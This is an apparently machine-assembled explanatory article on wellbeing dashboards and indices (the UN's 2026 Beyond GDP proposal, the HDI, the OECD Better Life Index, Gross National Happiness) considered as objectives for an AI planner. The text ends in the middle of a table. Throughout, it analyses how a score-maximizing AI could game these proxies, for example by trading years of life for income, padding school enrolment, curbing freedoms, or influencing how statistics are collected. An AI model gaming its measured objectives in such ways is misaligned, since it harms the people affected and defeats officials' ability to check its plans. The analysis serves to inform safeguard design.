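# Wellbeing dashboards and human development indices as targets for a powerful AI planner

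## Why people turn to several indicators, and what a strong planner changes

Wellbeing dashboards and human development indices are sets of statistics that governments and international bodies use to judge how well people live. They cover areas such as health, schooling, income, safety and life satisfaction. Most arose in response to gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year, which leaves out a lot. Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), former heads of government of Iceland and Scotland, note in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* that GDP rises when loggers fell a forest and when crews clean up an oil spill, but not when a parent looks after a child. A government that tracks several indicators is less likely to mistake a rise in GDP from logging for an improvement in people's lives.

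The same statistics could also help people judge plans that an AI system has drawn up. When a plan is too complex for anyone to follow by reading it closely, people can check little except its forecast effect on these familiar numbers.

### A plan approved on its forecasts

Suppose a government asks an AI system for a twenty-year plan for a poor river basin. The system returns several hundred thousand linked decisions about dams, clinics, land titles, school sites and subsidies. No ministry can trace how they interact, so the officials ask for a forecast on thirty indicators. They approve the plan because it is forecast to raise life expectancy by two years and incomes by a third, improve test scores and life satisfaction, and make the air cleaner, without making any of the thirty indicators worse.

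Using several indicators is reasonable, because one number is easy to push up in some stupid way and thirty are much harder. In the places people know, a valley with long lives, good schools and contented residents is usually a decent place to live. But nobody designed those places to score well on thirty indicators, and the pattern may not hold once a planner does.

### The vocabulary

An *indicator* is a measured quantity that stands for part of what people care about, as life expectancy stands for health. The officials' thirty forecasts, kept separate, form a *dashboard*. A *composite index* is a single number computed from several indicators by a fixed formula, called the *aggregation rule*. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, combines health, schooling and income. The aggregation rule determines how much of one indicator makes up for a loss in another. The *trade-off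 rate* is the amount of one indicator that keeps the index unchanged when another falls by one unit. If an index adds life expectancy in years to income in thousands of dollars, the trade-off rate is a thousand dollars for a year of life. Some rules also contain a *sufficiency threshold*, a level above which further gains in an indicator don't raise the index. If the threshold for clean water is 95% of households, for example, supplying the last 5% adds nothing.

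An *attribute* is any feature of the world that matters to people, whether or not it is measured. In the river basin, income and quiet nights are both attributes. If none of the thirty indicators tracks quiet, then quiet is an *omitted attribute*. Freedom is especially easy to omit because most indicators record what the economist Amartya Sen called *functionings*, the things a person actually does or is, rather than *capabilities*, the real freedom to achieve them. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally hungry, but only the person fasting could eat. A plan that assigned every adult in the basin to a job would sharply lower the unemployment figure while ending the freedom to choose one's work.

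The *planner* is whoever or whatever chooses plans by their effect on the indicators, such as a minister, a budget office or an AI system. A *proxy* is the measured objective that the planner optimizes in place of what people really want, such as a total score computed from the thirty forecasts. Theorists contrast the proxy with *true utility*, a function that ranks states of the world by everything people care about, so that a basin with high incomes and free speech ranks above one with the same incomes and no free speech. Planners use proxies because nobody can write that function down. The theorists' models also give each attribute a *lower bound*, the worst level it can reach. Free time, for example, cannot fall below zero hours a day.

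*Optimization pressure* is how hard and how widely a planner searches for ways to raise the measured objective. A system that generates and scores ten million proposals applies far more of it than a cabinet choosing among three. In AI training, the proxy is often a *reward model*, a trained program that scores an AI system's outputs. Training then pushes the system to raise those scores. For example, a reward model built from people's ratings of chatbot answers gives high scores to the kind of answer that raters liked.

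### Goodhart's law

The general warning about proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Central bankers had noticed steady statistical relations between the money supply and the rest of the economy. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart argued that such a relation tends to break down once officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

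People use indicators in quite different ways. A statistical office that publishes the infant mortality rate uses it as a description. As long as nobody's pay or plan depends on the figure, there is no particular reason for it to drift away from what it measures. A health minister who sees the rate go up, sends someone to find out why and then changes the budget is using the rate to inform a judgment, and remains free to disbelieve it. A planner that maximizes a score makes no such inquiry. It ranks the options by score and takes the top one, so whatever is absent from the score plays no part in the choice. A dashboard that has served a statistical office well for decades may therefore still be a poor target for a maximizer.

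If each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then on average half of the top score is error. The best-scoring of ten plans has an average true value of about 1.1, and its score overstates that by another 1.1. For the best of a million plans, both figures are about 3.4. The larger search triples the overstatement, but it also finds a better plan. In this mild form, Goodhart's law is little more than a reason to discount forecasts.

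The problem becomes dangerous only if the planner can also raise the score by sacrificing something the score leaves out. Money, land and working hours are limited, so the plans that most improve thirty measured things will tend to take resources from unmeasured ones. Searching harder for high-scoring plans can then make people actually worse off, not just worse off than forecast. Theorists have proved versions of this, but their results depend heavily on their assumptions.

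### Two kinds of false success, two ways of adding measures

Indicators can improve while people end up worse off, because real gains can come with losses in something unmeasured. In the basin, incomes went up but families lost their evenings. An indicator can also improve without any change in what it is meant to measure, as when the homicide rate falls because police start filing killings as accidents.

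People who want more measures can add them in two ways. *Breadth* means adding indicators of different things, which makes it harder for a plan to sacrifice something unmeasured. If the dashboard includes free time, a plan that takes away people's evenings no longer looks harmless. Breadth does little about killings that police record under the wrong category. *Redundancy* means adding separate measures of the same thing, which helps expose false readings. If hospital records and a household survey also count violent deaths, someone will notice when only the police figure falls. But extra measures of homicide do nothing to protect free time.

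In the arithmetic above, averaging four measures of the same value, each with its own independent error, reduces error from half of the top score to a fifth. The highest-scoring of a million plans then has a true value of about 4.3 instead of 3.4. This improvement depends on the errors being independent. If all four measures draw on one ministry's database, anyone who edits the database changes all four. This is a bigger worry with a strong planner, because a system able to reorganize a river basin may well be able to affect how people there collect statistics.

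### The United Nations dashboard of 2026

*Counting What Counts* (2026), by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, shows the current state of dashboard design. The UN Secretary-General appointed the group of fourteen specialists in economics, statistics and development in May 2025, at the request of member states. A year later they proposed 31 indicators in four components, taking close to half of them from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members adopted for 2030.

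| Component | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Foundational principles (5) | Conflict deaths; experience of discrimination; violence by intimate partners; greenhouse gas emissions; biodiversity intactness |
| Current well-being (14) | Household disposable income; labour underutilization; time spent on unpaid care and housework; healthy life expectancy; low birthweight; reading and mathematics proficiency; digital skills; homicides; feeling safe after dark; life satisfaction; loneliness; satisfaction with public services; fine particles in city air; safe drinking water |
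| Equity and inclusion (6) | Wealth share of the richest 1%; income inequality; poverty; women's hourly earnings relative to men's; rural people within 2 km of an all-season road; overlapping deprivations |
| Sustainability and resilience (6) | Produced capital; young people outside work and education; years of life lost to early death; trust in other people; confidence in the civil service; environmental assets |

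Nearly all of these indicators cover different subjects, so few of them check one another. The clearest exception is in security, where a homicide count sits beside a survey question about walking alone at night. If police misfiled killings, the survey would still show that residents were afraid. Healthy life expectancy and years of life lost also overlap, but both rely on death records, so one bad register could distort both. Several indicators can also improve without any improvement in what they are meant to measure. A government can raise the rural road figure by moving villagers to the roadside instead of building roads. Reported partner violence can fall because women become afraid to tell an interviewer about it. An ordinary ministry would rarely think of using such methods on purpose, but a planner that searches millions of options for a higher score can find them without thinking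 of them as cheating.

The group wrote that forced disappearances, torture, extrajudicial killings and crimes against humanity "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics", and asked for normative commitments, qualitative monitoring and institutional safeguards alongside the indicators. This is probably the most important passage in the document for anyone thinking of handing the dashboard to a planner that would maximize it. Torture that changed none of the 31 indicators would not lower the planner's score, so protection against it has to come from rules and people outside the dashboard.

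The indicators also mostly measure outcomes at home, so they could miss the harm from a plan that shifted its pollution to a neighbouring country. The group recommended new measures of such spillovers. Several indicators arrive two to four years late on average, and the figures on partner violence, though available for nearly 80% of countries, cover only 2018. Officials who approve a plan based on its forecasts may therefore wait a long time for data on what actually happened.

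The members could not agree on a headline index. They saw the case for one, because a dashboard doesn't show whether the country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another gets worse. They described two possible designs. One would take household income per person and adjust it up if inequality is below a fixed global reference level, or down if it is above. The other would make the same adjustment, then cut the score wherever health, environmental quality or some other dimension fell short of a benchmark such as the median, making the benchmark a kind of sufficiency threshold. The group found drawbacks in every way of setting weights. It called the equal weights of the Human Development Index transparent but "essentially arbitrary". Weights taken from statistical patterns hide the value judgments, weights from expert panels depend on who sits on the panel, and people's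 own preferences are hard to elicit.

A committee can leave that question open, but a maximizer needs an aggregation rule to choose between plans when some indicators rise and others fall. If officials don't supply a rule, the system's design or training will determine one that nobody has debated. Even rejecting every plan that lowers any indicator would be a very strict aggregation rule.

### The talks since May, and the critics

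Governments began formal talks on 7 May 2026, the day the group presented its work, with Spain and Guyana as facilitators. According to the United Nations (2026), more than 160 submissions informed a paper sent to member states on 4 September, and opinion was still divided on headline numbers. Some wanted none, some wanted a few, and some wanted a single composite index. The process resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia, with thematic sessions and consultations planned before negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Some countries already have much of the data. The research institute IISD reported that, at a UN side event in July, a Mexican official said Mexico had linked existing data to 21 of the 31 indicators, and a British official said the United Kingdom reports on 59 indicators of its own.

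Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed about a dozen published reactions to the proposal and found wide agreement that GDP is not enough, but very little on what should come next. Some commentators thought 31 indicators were too diffuse for governments to set priorities by. Others found biodiversity and the global commons thinly covered, and several doubted that any dashboard could displace GDP without an equally simple number. In *Towards A New Compass of Progress*, Tsuyuki-Tomlinson (2026) called headline indices critically important, arguing that scattered measures fail to steer decisions. Shortly before the proposal, the Club of Rome had asked for perhaps twenty core indicators at most in *Moving beyond GDP is no longer a rhetorical ambition* (2026). It also wanted an overall index that avoids simple weighted averages, because these can mask a country's weaknesses. A World Economic Forum (2026)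 article instead favoured clearly separating output, material living standards and non-material outcomes.

Most of these critics have human readers in mind, for whom the list probably is too long. But much of their advice is wrong for an AI planner. Software can easily track 31 indicators or 3,000, and cutting the list to twenty could leave eleven more things open to sacrifice. A single headline number would help voters and journalists, but it would also give the planner a ready-made target. The objection to simple averages does apply to AI planners. Under a plain average with no cap, a large enough gain in income can offset any loss of health, and a planner that searches widely is the most likely to find a plan that makes that trade.

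### The question and the evidence

Does a planner that is very good at raising whatever people measure do less damage when it must raise many indicators instead of one, and which kinds of damage remain? Five kinds of evidence bear on this. The formulas of the Human Development Index, the OECD's Better Life Index and Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index determine which actions would raise each index. Mathematical results describe what happens to attributes that the objective leaves out. Field studies record how officials, schools and hospitals behaved when they had several targets to meet. Several governments have adopted dashboards, including New Zealand, which later repealed the wellbeing provisions of its budget law. Researchers have also trained AI systems on several reward signals at once.

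Neither kind of evidence fully matches the river basin case. The officials worked in real societies but could search only a handful of options, while the AI systems searched far more widely but on tasks far smaller than running a country.

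## The Human Development Index: what its formula rewards

The Human Development Index (HDI) is the best-known composite index of wellbeing, and its formula is simple enough that one can work out on paper what a maximizer would do with it. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq launched it in 1990 in the first *Human Development Report* of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). Haq thought that only another single number could compete with national output for politicians' attention. Amartya Sen, who helped him design the index, doubted at first that one crude figure could capture something as complicated as human development, but Haq persuaded him that few people would read the tables behind it.

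### Three indices, multiplied

UNDP turns each of the HDI's four indicators into a number between 0 and 1 based on where a country falls between a minimum and a maximum, which it calls goalposts. Its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set these goalposts as follows.

| Dimension | Indicator | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
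| Schooling | Years a child starting school can expect | 0 | 18 |
| Schooling | Mean years that adults have completed | 0 | 15 |
| Income | Gross national income per head, adjusted for local prices | $100 | $75,000 |

The minimum for life expectancy is 20 years because no country in the twentieth century had a lower one. The maximum for expected schooling is 18 years, enough for a master's degree in most countries. The income minimum is very low because official figures for the poorest economies miss much of what people grow and make for themselves. The index uses the logarithm of income, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 raises the income score as much as going from $10,000 to $20,000. UNDP reasons that each extra dollar does less to widen what a person can do.

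A worked example for Benin in 2023 shows how the Human Development Index (HDI) is calculated. A life expectancy of 60.8 years gives a health index of 0.628. Children could expect 10.4 years of school, which gives 0.578, and adults had completed an average of 3.2 years, which gives 0.213. The education index is the mean of these two values, 0.396. An income of $3,806 per person gives an income index of 0.550. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three indices, the cube root of 0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550, which is 0.515.

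Until 2010 UNDP used the arithmetic mean of the three indices. Under that rule, a country with indices of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 ties with a country that scores 0.6 on all three. Under the geometric mean, the first country's score drops to 0.545.

### What a year of life costs

Suppose a plan shortens lives, raises incomes and leaves schooling alone. The HDI stays the same as long as the health index times the income index stays the same. With LE for life expectancy and Y for income per head, that means keeping this product constant:

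(LE − 20) × ln(Y/100)

Losing one year shrinks the first factor by a fraction 1/(LE − 20). Gaining one dollar adds 1/Y to the logarithm, which enlarges the second factor by a fraction 1/(Y ln(Y/100)). Dividing the first fraction by the second gives the trade-off rate, the extra yearly income per head that offsets one lost year of life expectancy:

Y × ln(Y/100) / (LE − 20)

In a country with an income of $1,000 per person and a life expectancy of 60, one more year of life expectancy raises the index by as much as 1,000 × 2.30 / 40, or about $58, of extra income per person. At $50,000 and 82 years, the equivalent is 50,000 × 6.21 / 62, or about $5,000. In the index, an extra year is therefore worth about 6% of income in the poor country and 10% in the rich one.

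The formula is exact only for small changes, but large gains in income can also offset large losses in life expectancy. If the river basin started with an income of $1,000 per person and a life expectancy of 60 years, a planner scored on the HDI alone could raise incomes by the promised one-third and cut life expectancy by 4.4 years without lowering its score.

With the same goalposts, the arithmetic mean values a year of life expectancy at Y × ln(750) / 65, or about 10% of income in every country. The geometric mean's value is that amount multiplied by the income index and divided by the health index. It therefore puts a lower dollar value on a year of life wherever the income index is below the health index, as it is in most poor countries. In the $1,000 example, it would take $102 to offset the lost year under the arithmetic mean, instead of $58.

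For very large swaps, the geometric mean is safer than the arithmetic mean, but less so than one might hope. Under the geometric mean, raising income from $1,000 to $75,000 could offset a fall in life expectancy from 60 to 34, compared with a fall from 60 to 20 under the arithmetic mean.

### Fifty-one cents in Zimbabwe

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, calculated how much extra average annual income would offset the loss of a year of life expectancy in each country under the new HDI formula. The amount was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe could have raised its HDI with a policy that added 52 cents to average annual income and took a year off life expectancy. The amount in the richest country was more than 17,000 times that in the poorest, while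 its income was only 460 times as high. The switch to the geometric mean had lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries, which Ravallion found puzzling after twenty years of Human Development Reports that emphasized health.

The half-dollar figure depends heavily on the income floor. In 2010 the floor was $163, the lowest national income on record, which was Zimbabwe's own in 2008. The 2010 report gave Zimbabwe an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47 years, so the trade-off rate is 176 × ln(176/163) / 27, or $0.50. The same calculation for Liberia, at $320 and 59.1 years, gives $5.52. Both results are within a cent of Ravallion's figures.

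UNDP has since lowered the floor to $100, which would have raised the Zimbabwean rate sevenfold to $3.69, still only 2% of a tiny income. Ravallion blamed the geometric mean more than the new goalposts, though he granted that other goalposts would have made the result less extreme. The extreme figure depends on both. When a formula multiplies its components, the whole score falls toward zero as any one of them does, so a few cents can outweigh a year of life in a country just above the income floor, and the level of the floor determines which countries those are.

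### Two defences of the formula

Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, answered the critics at the time by arguing that the HDI measures capabilities. It is not a utility function or a social welfare function, he said, so its trade-off rates don't put a value on life. A little money enormously widens the options of very poor people, because it buys food and shelter, but adds almost nothing to the options of the rich. He also defended the geometric mean, on the grounds that a country that has just been through an HIV epidemic should emphasize health more than it did before, and a formula with fixed weights on the three indices can't reflect that.

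Ravallion, in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez couldn't both dismiss the trade-offs as irrelevant and praise the new formula for improving them. He agreed that fixed weights were a flaw but preferred an index from the economist Satya Chakravarty, which raises each component to a power below one and averages the results, without taking a logarithm of income. With a power of one half and the 2025 goalposts, the Chakravarty index values a year of life at about $160 in the $1,000 country and $960 in the $50,000 country. These rates are much closer together than the HDI's, but a planner could still use them to trade years of life against income.

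The economist Marc Fleurbaey later defended the formula against a related objection from Sudhir Anand, who had worked with Sen on the income component. Anand objected that an extra year of life adds more to the HDI of a rich country than to that of a poor one. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, thinks this is right, because anyone would rather spend an extra year with the income and education of Italy than with those of Zimbabwe. In his view, the larger benefit doesn't mean that rich countries should get help first, since a sensible view of world welfare favours the worst off. Lives in poor countries would come second only if the world tried to maximize the unweighted sum of national HDIs, which he called "a very unappealing objective".

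Both replies are reasonable advice on how to read the index. Rodríguez's point that the HDI is not a welfare function doesn't help once a planner maximizes the index, because the planner then treats it as one. His case for the geometric mean is stronger here, since the formula does push a planner towards whatever a country lacks most.

Fleurbaey's argument works for a planner in charge of a single country, who doesn't have to choose between Italians and Zimbabweans, but it doesn't remove the 52-cent problem within Zimbabwe. He notes that a multiplicative formula makes sense if zero on each scale marks a catastrophe so bad that nothing else matters. UNDP's own remark about unrecorded production suggests that people living on an official $176 a year were poor but not in that kind of catastrophe.

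Fleurbaey's exception applies to a planner that runs several countries and is scored on their total HDI, and it is easy to imagine an aid agency setting up an AI system that way. Daily Baltic's *Estonia holds 37th place in UN human development ranking* (2026) gives Estonia an HDI of 0.904 and a life expectancy of 79.5 years. One more year of life expectancy would add about 0.0051 to Estonia's HDI and 0.0042 to Benin's. An extra $100 of income per head would add ten times as much to Benin's HDI as to Estonia's. If costs were the same in both countries, the planner would send money to Benin and doctors to Estonia.

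### How a planner would raise the score

The index gives no credit for gains above a set maximum on each indicator. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025) lists Türkiye's expected schooling as 19.8 years, but the index counts only 18 of them. Without that cap, the country would score 0.871 instead of 0.853. In 2023, nine countries were above the income maximum of $75,000 a head, and Hong Kong was above the life expectancy maximum of 85 years. A planner could let those figures fall to the maximum without lowering the score, and would do so in exchange for a little more schooling. The caps also do some good, because a planner that has reached $75,000 a head has no further reason to sacrifice free time or forests for income, though it has no reason to protect them either.

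Below the caps, the distribution of gains does not affect the index. Suppose a hundred people earn $1,000 each a year, and one of them starts to receive an extra $100,000 a year. Average income doubles and the HDI rises by 9%, though the other ninety-nine people gain nothing. A planner scored on the HDI will therefore make a few investors very rich if that is easier than raising the wages of a million farmers.

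Schooling is probably the easiest component to inflate. UNDP calculates expected years of schooling from current enrolment and averages the result with the mean years that adults have completed. The adult figure changes slowly because it includes people who left school decades ago, but enrolment can change within a year. If Benin kept every child on the school rolls for 18 years, its HDI would rise from 0.515 to 0.594, moving it from UNDP's "low" category to "medium". Neither indicator measures whether anyone learns to read. UNDP chose a plain average so that poor countries would get credit for putting children in school even when few adults had attended. That is sensible for ranking countries, but it lets a planner offset low adult schooling by raising enrolment.

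Brunei's long-term plan, Wawasan Brunei 2035, aims for a quality of life among the ten best in the world, as measured by the HDI. In the 2025 edition Brunei came 60th with 0.837, 51 places below its rank for income. Its income of $75,827 a head was already past the cap, so more oil and gas revenue would not raise its score unless the government spent it on health or schooling. Here the formula rewards sensible spending, since Brunei trails other rich countries in both.

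However, the formula also rewards bad policy. Keeping every young Bruneian enrolled for 18 years, up from 13.7, would raise Brunei's score to 0.883 even if students learned nothing in the extra years. Reaching the maximum on both schooling indicators would raise it to about 0.948, at the edge of the top ten, with no change in life expectancy. These calculations are not evidence of what Brunei's education ministry has done. A human ministry also has to answer to parents who notice when their children are wasting their time.

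### Wider versions of the index

UNDP publishes variants of the HDI that account for some of what it omits. The Inequality-adjusted HDI reduces each of the three indices according to the inequality in that dimension. The reduction depends on the ratio of the geometric to the arithmetic mean across individuals, which equals one when everyone has the same and falls as gaps widen. The adjustment lowers Nepal's 2023 score from 0.622 to 0.437. Open Magazine's *What Does India's New HDI Status Mean?* (2026) reports that India has just entered the "high" category, with an HDI of exactly 0.700, and that adjusting for inequality lowers its score by 30%.

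The inequality-adjusted variant would stop a planner from raising the score by enriching one person in a hundred. In that example, the adjusted score falls by 12%, which is itself a problem because nobody became worse off. The score falls because the inequality ratio has average income in its denominator, while the income index rises only with the logarithm of average income. A large gain at the top therefore lowers the ratio by a greater proportion than it raises the index.

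If survey income and national income are treated as the same, any gain to a person in Nepal who earns more than about 1.35 times the average lowers the country's score. A planner could therefore raise the score by destroying the incomes of the better-off. Giving the money to the poor would raise it more, and the planner would presumably do that if it were easy. Where redistribution is slow or loses money along the way, destroying income might be the more effective way to raise the score.

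UNDP also publishes a version adjusted for planetary pressures. It multiplies the HDI by a factor that averages two indicators, carbon dioxide emissions per head and the weight of raw materials that a country's consumption requires. UNDP scales each against the highest level recorded since 1990 (Qatar's in both cases). The adjustment lowers China's HDI from 0.797 to 0.644. The emissions figure covers only emissions on a country's own territory, so a country can lower it by moving a steelworks abroad. The materials figure includes imports, so it would still count part of the relocated production. This is one of the few places in the HDI family where two indicators check each other.

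Every new component also adds new trade-off rates. At China's life expectancy of 78, cutting emissions by one tonne per person makes up for losing about 1.4 years of life expectancy. That rate results from Qatar's emissions in 1997 and a decision to average two numbers. It may be defensible, given the harm climate change could do to people elsewhere and later, but it's hard to believe anyone would choose it on purpose.

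UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories and kept it separate from the HDI. The new index covers how far people can reach, respect and protect nature. Countries with low HDIs average 0.62 on it and countries with very high HDIs average 0.61. UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns* adds that countries in the middle score lowest. The 2026 report also found that the global HDI rose by just 0.001 in 2025, the slowest progress since the HDI began, outside the pandemic years.

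Even with human planners, a rising HDI has not reliably come with a better relationship to nature. Richer countries protect more habitat and offer better access to open space in cities, but they emit more. An AI planner maximizing the HDI would have no reason to improve on that record. If the nature index is kept separate, officials could at least see the damage, though they would still have to decide how much of it to accept.

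### A higher score with fewer choices

UNDP defines human development as "a process of enlarging people's choices", and its technical notes describe each dimension index as a proxy for capabilities. But the HDI measures functionings: how long people live, how many years they spend in school and how much they earn. In free countries these probably track choice fairly well, because people with more money and education usually have more options.

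A planner could raise the index while reducing people's freedom. It could ban motorcycles, alcohol and mountaineering, keep everyone in education until 24 and then outlaw part-time work. Life expectancy, schooling and income might all rise. Many of these measures can be reasonably defended individually, which would make the whole plan harder to reject. Versions of the index that account for inequality and environmental pressure don't solve this problem, because a society can do well on both without being free.

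One response is to list the capabilities that matter and protect all of them. Sen has always declined to write a general list of this kind. He accepts lists made for a particular purpose, such as the one in the HDI, but objects to a single fixed list that theorists draw up without public discussion, because people need to argue about what matters to them and may change their minds. For an AI planner, this would mean that no set of indicators is final and that a plan must preserve people's freedom to revise the set. Scoring a planner on this year's list gives it no incentive to preserve that freedom.

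The philosopher Martha Nussbaum does offer a list, though she too regards it as open to revision. Her ten central capabilities are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason (the ability to form one's own idea of a good life); affiliation with others; concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. The HDI partly covers life and bodily health through life expectancy; senses, imagination and thought through schooling; and control over one's material environment through income. It does not measure assault, friendship, play or the right to vote.

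Nussbaum also gives each capability its own threshold, a minimum that governments owe to everyone. Having plenty of one capability does not excuse a shortfall in another. No amount of income could therefore make up for a life cut short, which rules out the 52-cent trade in Zimbabwe. This rule is much stricter than any of the averages above, and it seems clearly better than the HDI as a constraint on a planner.

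Nussbaum's list is hard to measure because she wants governments to secure options and leave adults free not to take them. A compulsory hour of play each day, for example, would not count. Indicators based on her list would have to capture what people could have done but didn't, which death registers and school rolls don't record.

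## The Better Life Index and Gross National Happiness: chosen weights and sufficiency thresholds

UNDP chose equal weights for the HDI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, lets visitors to its Better Life Index choose their own weights. Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index records whether each person has reached a sufficiency threshold on each of 33 indicators, and gives no credit for exceeding it.

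### Eleven topics with adjustable weights

The Better Life Index dates from 2011 and compares countries on eleven topics: income and wealth, work and job quality, housing, health, knowledge and skills, environmental quality, subjective well-being, safety, work-life balance, social connections and civic engagement. The OECD launched the current version in November 2025 as part of a Well-being Data Monitor with three interactive dashboards and over 80 indicators (OECD, 2025). The index uses 24 of these indicators, one to three per topic. Work and job quality, for example, combines the employment rate, the gender pay gap and long working hours.

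The OECD converts each indicator to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula

(value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

and subtracts the result from 1 when the indicator measures something bad, such as homicide. It then averages the indicators within each topic. Users rate each topic from 0 to 10, starting from a default of 5, and a topic's weight is its rating divided by the sum of all the ratings. Someone who gives knowledge and skills a 10 and leaves the other ten topics at 5 gives it a weight of 10/60, or 16.7%, and each of the others 8.3%. A country's score is the weighted sum of its topic scores.

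The HDI has fixed goalposts, but the Better Life Index sets each indicator's minimum and maximum at the results of the worst and best countries. That is fine for comparing countries, but it creates strange incentives for a planner. A country in last place on an indicator scores 0 on it however bad things get, so a planner running that country can let the indicator deteriorate without lowering its score.

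A country's score can also rise because of harm done elsewhere. Suppose the safest country has no homicides and the most violent has 20 per 100,000 people. A country with 3 per 100,000 then scores 0.85. If the rate in the most violent country doubles, that score rises to 0.925, even though the country's own homicide rate hasn't changed. Anyone using the index as a target would first have to hold the best and worst values constant.

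### One topic up, another down

Suppose a user gives equal weight to income and health and no weight to anything else. A country that scores 0.6 on both has an overall score of 0.6. If a planner raises the income score to 1.0, the best in the OECD, while the health score falls to 0.25, the overall score rises to 0.625. The plan counts as an improvement even though the health score has fallen by more than half.

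If the user gives health twice the weight of income, the same plan scores 0.5 and fails. But the planner can then propose a plan with income at 1.0 and health at 0.41, which scores 0.607. Raising the weight on health makes each loss of health lower the score more, but it doesn't rule any loss out. In a weighted sum, each unit of health lost lowers the score by the same amount, however little health remains, so the planner can keep trading it away at the same rate until none is left.

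A geometric mean, as in the HDI, would lower the first plan's score to 0.5 even with equal weights. *What matters the most to people?* (Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto, 2018) explains why the OECD didn't use one. The arithmetic mean is easier to interpret and ranks countries in nearly the same order. A geometric mean would also give a country zero for a whole topic if it came last on one indicator.

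These are good reasons for ranking existing countries, but the similar rankings are not reassuring when a planner is choosing among plans. The two formulas disagree most about lopsided results, such as great wealth with terrible health. Few real countries look like that, but a planner searching for high scores under the arithmetic mean will consider those cases.

### What users chose

Balestra and her colleagues analysed the weights that about 130,000 users had shared with the OECD by the end of 2017. Users gave the most weight to health, followed by life satisfaction, education and work-life balance. Safety, environmental quality, housing, jobs, income and community came next, and civic engagement came last. Men gave income more weight than women did, and people over 55 cared more about civic engagement than younger people did.

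These users were not a representative sample. Only 41% were women and 3% were 65 or older, and the website couldn't tell whether someone had responded more than once. It also never asked users to make a trade-off. If a user rates health 5 and every other topic 4, health gets 11.1% of the total weight and each other topic gets 8.9%. In the index, a gain of 1.25 points in any other topic then offsets a one-point loss in health, though the user may have meant only that health is very important.

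Users' average weights are close to equal weights, which would be 9.1% each. Among roughly 4,000 users who completed a longer questionnaire, education received about 10% and income a little over 8%. Individual users' weights varied, but age, sex, region and the living conditions in their country explained only 1 or 2% of the variation. A government that wanted a planner to use "the public's weights" would therefore end up close to the default of equal weights, with slightly less weight on voting and political voice.

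In the longer questionnaire, people also gave more weight to most topics when they were satisfied with that part of their own lives. The link is weak: for education, moving from the bottom to the top of the ten-point satisfaction scale is associated with about 0.7 percentage points more weight. But if satisfaction affects the weights, a planner that kept updating them would have a perverse incentive. As community life got worse, people would give it less weight, and further damage would lower the planner's score less.

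The variety of weights that citizens choose could be more useful than the average. Officials could require a plan to raise the score under every chosen set of weights. If even one person puts all the weight on health, a plan that lowers the health score would fail. This rule would be very hard to satisfy, and it would still cover only the index's eleven topics.

### What no weight can protect

The OECD's Better Life Index lets users choose how much weight to give each listed topic, but anything unlisted has a weight of zero for every user. Someone who cares most about freedom of religion, for example, has no topic for it. They can raise the weight on civic engagement, but its headline indicators measure voter turnout and whether people feel they have a say in what the government does. Users can also set a listed topic to zero, and if a user did this for civic engagement, a planner could cancel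 elections without lowering that user's score.

The Better Life Index also covers only current well-being. The OECD separately measures the resources that will sustain well-being, which it groups into natural, human, social and economic capital. A government could raise its score by borrowing heavily to increase household incomes this year, because the index excludes public debt, which the OECD counts under economic capital. The index omits greenhouse gas emissions and the extinction risk of species too. The OECD keeps the two groups of measures apart so that readers can see whether a country is improving life now in ways that will make it worse later. That requires looking at both groups, and a planner that maximizes the index uses only the first.

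Some damage to current well-being would also take years to appear in the data. Three of the six headline indicators on community relationships come from time-use surveys, which most countries last ran before 2018 and some as long ago as 2006. If a plan left people with much less free time in the evening, the published figures might not change for a decade.

The OECD publishes its wider set of indicators in the report series *How's Life?*, which has no overall score. In *How's Life? 2024*, Fleischer (2024) calls the report a diagnostic tool for decision makers and makes no policy recommendations. For officials who want to check a planner's work, it is a better model than the Better Life Index because it contains much more information and no formula for trading one indicator against another.

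The Better Life Index has a further weakness that Bhutan's index avoids. *Towards a distribution-sensitive Better Life Index* points out that the OECD's index used only national figures, so it ignored how well-being was spread among people within a country. The OECD's headline indicators now include the gender pay gap and the ratio between the incomes of the richest and poorest fifths, but these still can't show whether the people with low incomes are also the ones who are ill, lonely and badly housed. Showing that requires asking the same people about all of these things.

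### Gross National Happiness

Jigme Singye Wangchuck, Bhutan's fourth king, proposed Gross National Happiness in the 1970s as a better aim for government than economic growth. The Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies later turned it into an index. The Centre interviewed 11,052 people aged 15 and over for its third and latest full survey, in 2022. *GNH 2022* (Ura, Alkire and colleagues, 2023) describes the index's nine domains and their 33 indicators, each of which has a sufficiency threshold.

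| Domain | Indicators | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological wellbeing | Life satisfaction; positive emotions; negative emotions; spirituality | At least 19 on a life satisfaction scale from 5 to 25 |
| Health | Self-rated health; healthy days; disability; mental health | At least 26 healthy days in the past month |
| Time use | Work; sleep | No more than eight hours of work |
| Education | Literacy; schooling; knowledge; values | Six years of school |
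| Culture | Artisan skills; cultural participation; native language; traditional etiquette | Six days of community events in the past year |
| Good governance | Political participation; services; government performance; fundamental rights | Plans to vote and has attended a local meeting in the past year |
| Community vitality | Donations of time and money; safety; community relationships; family | Not a victim of crime in the past year |
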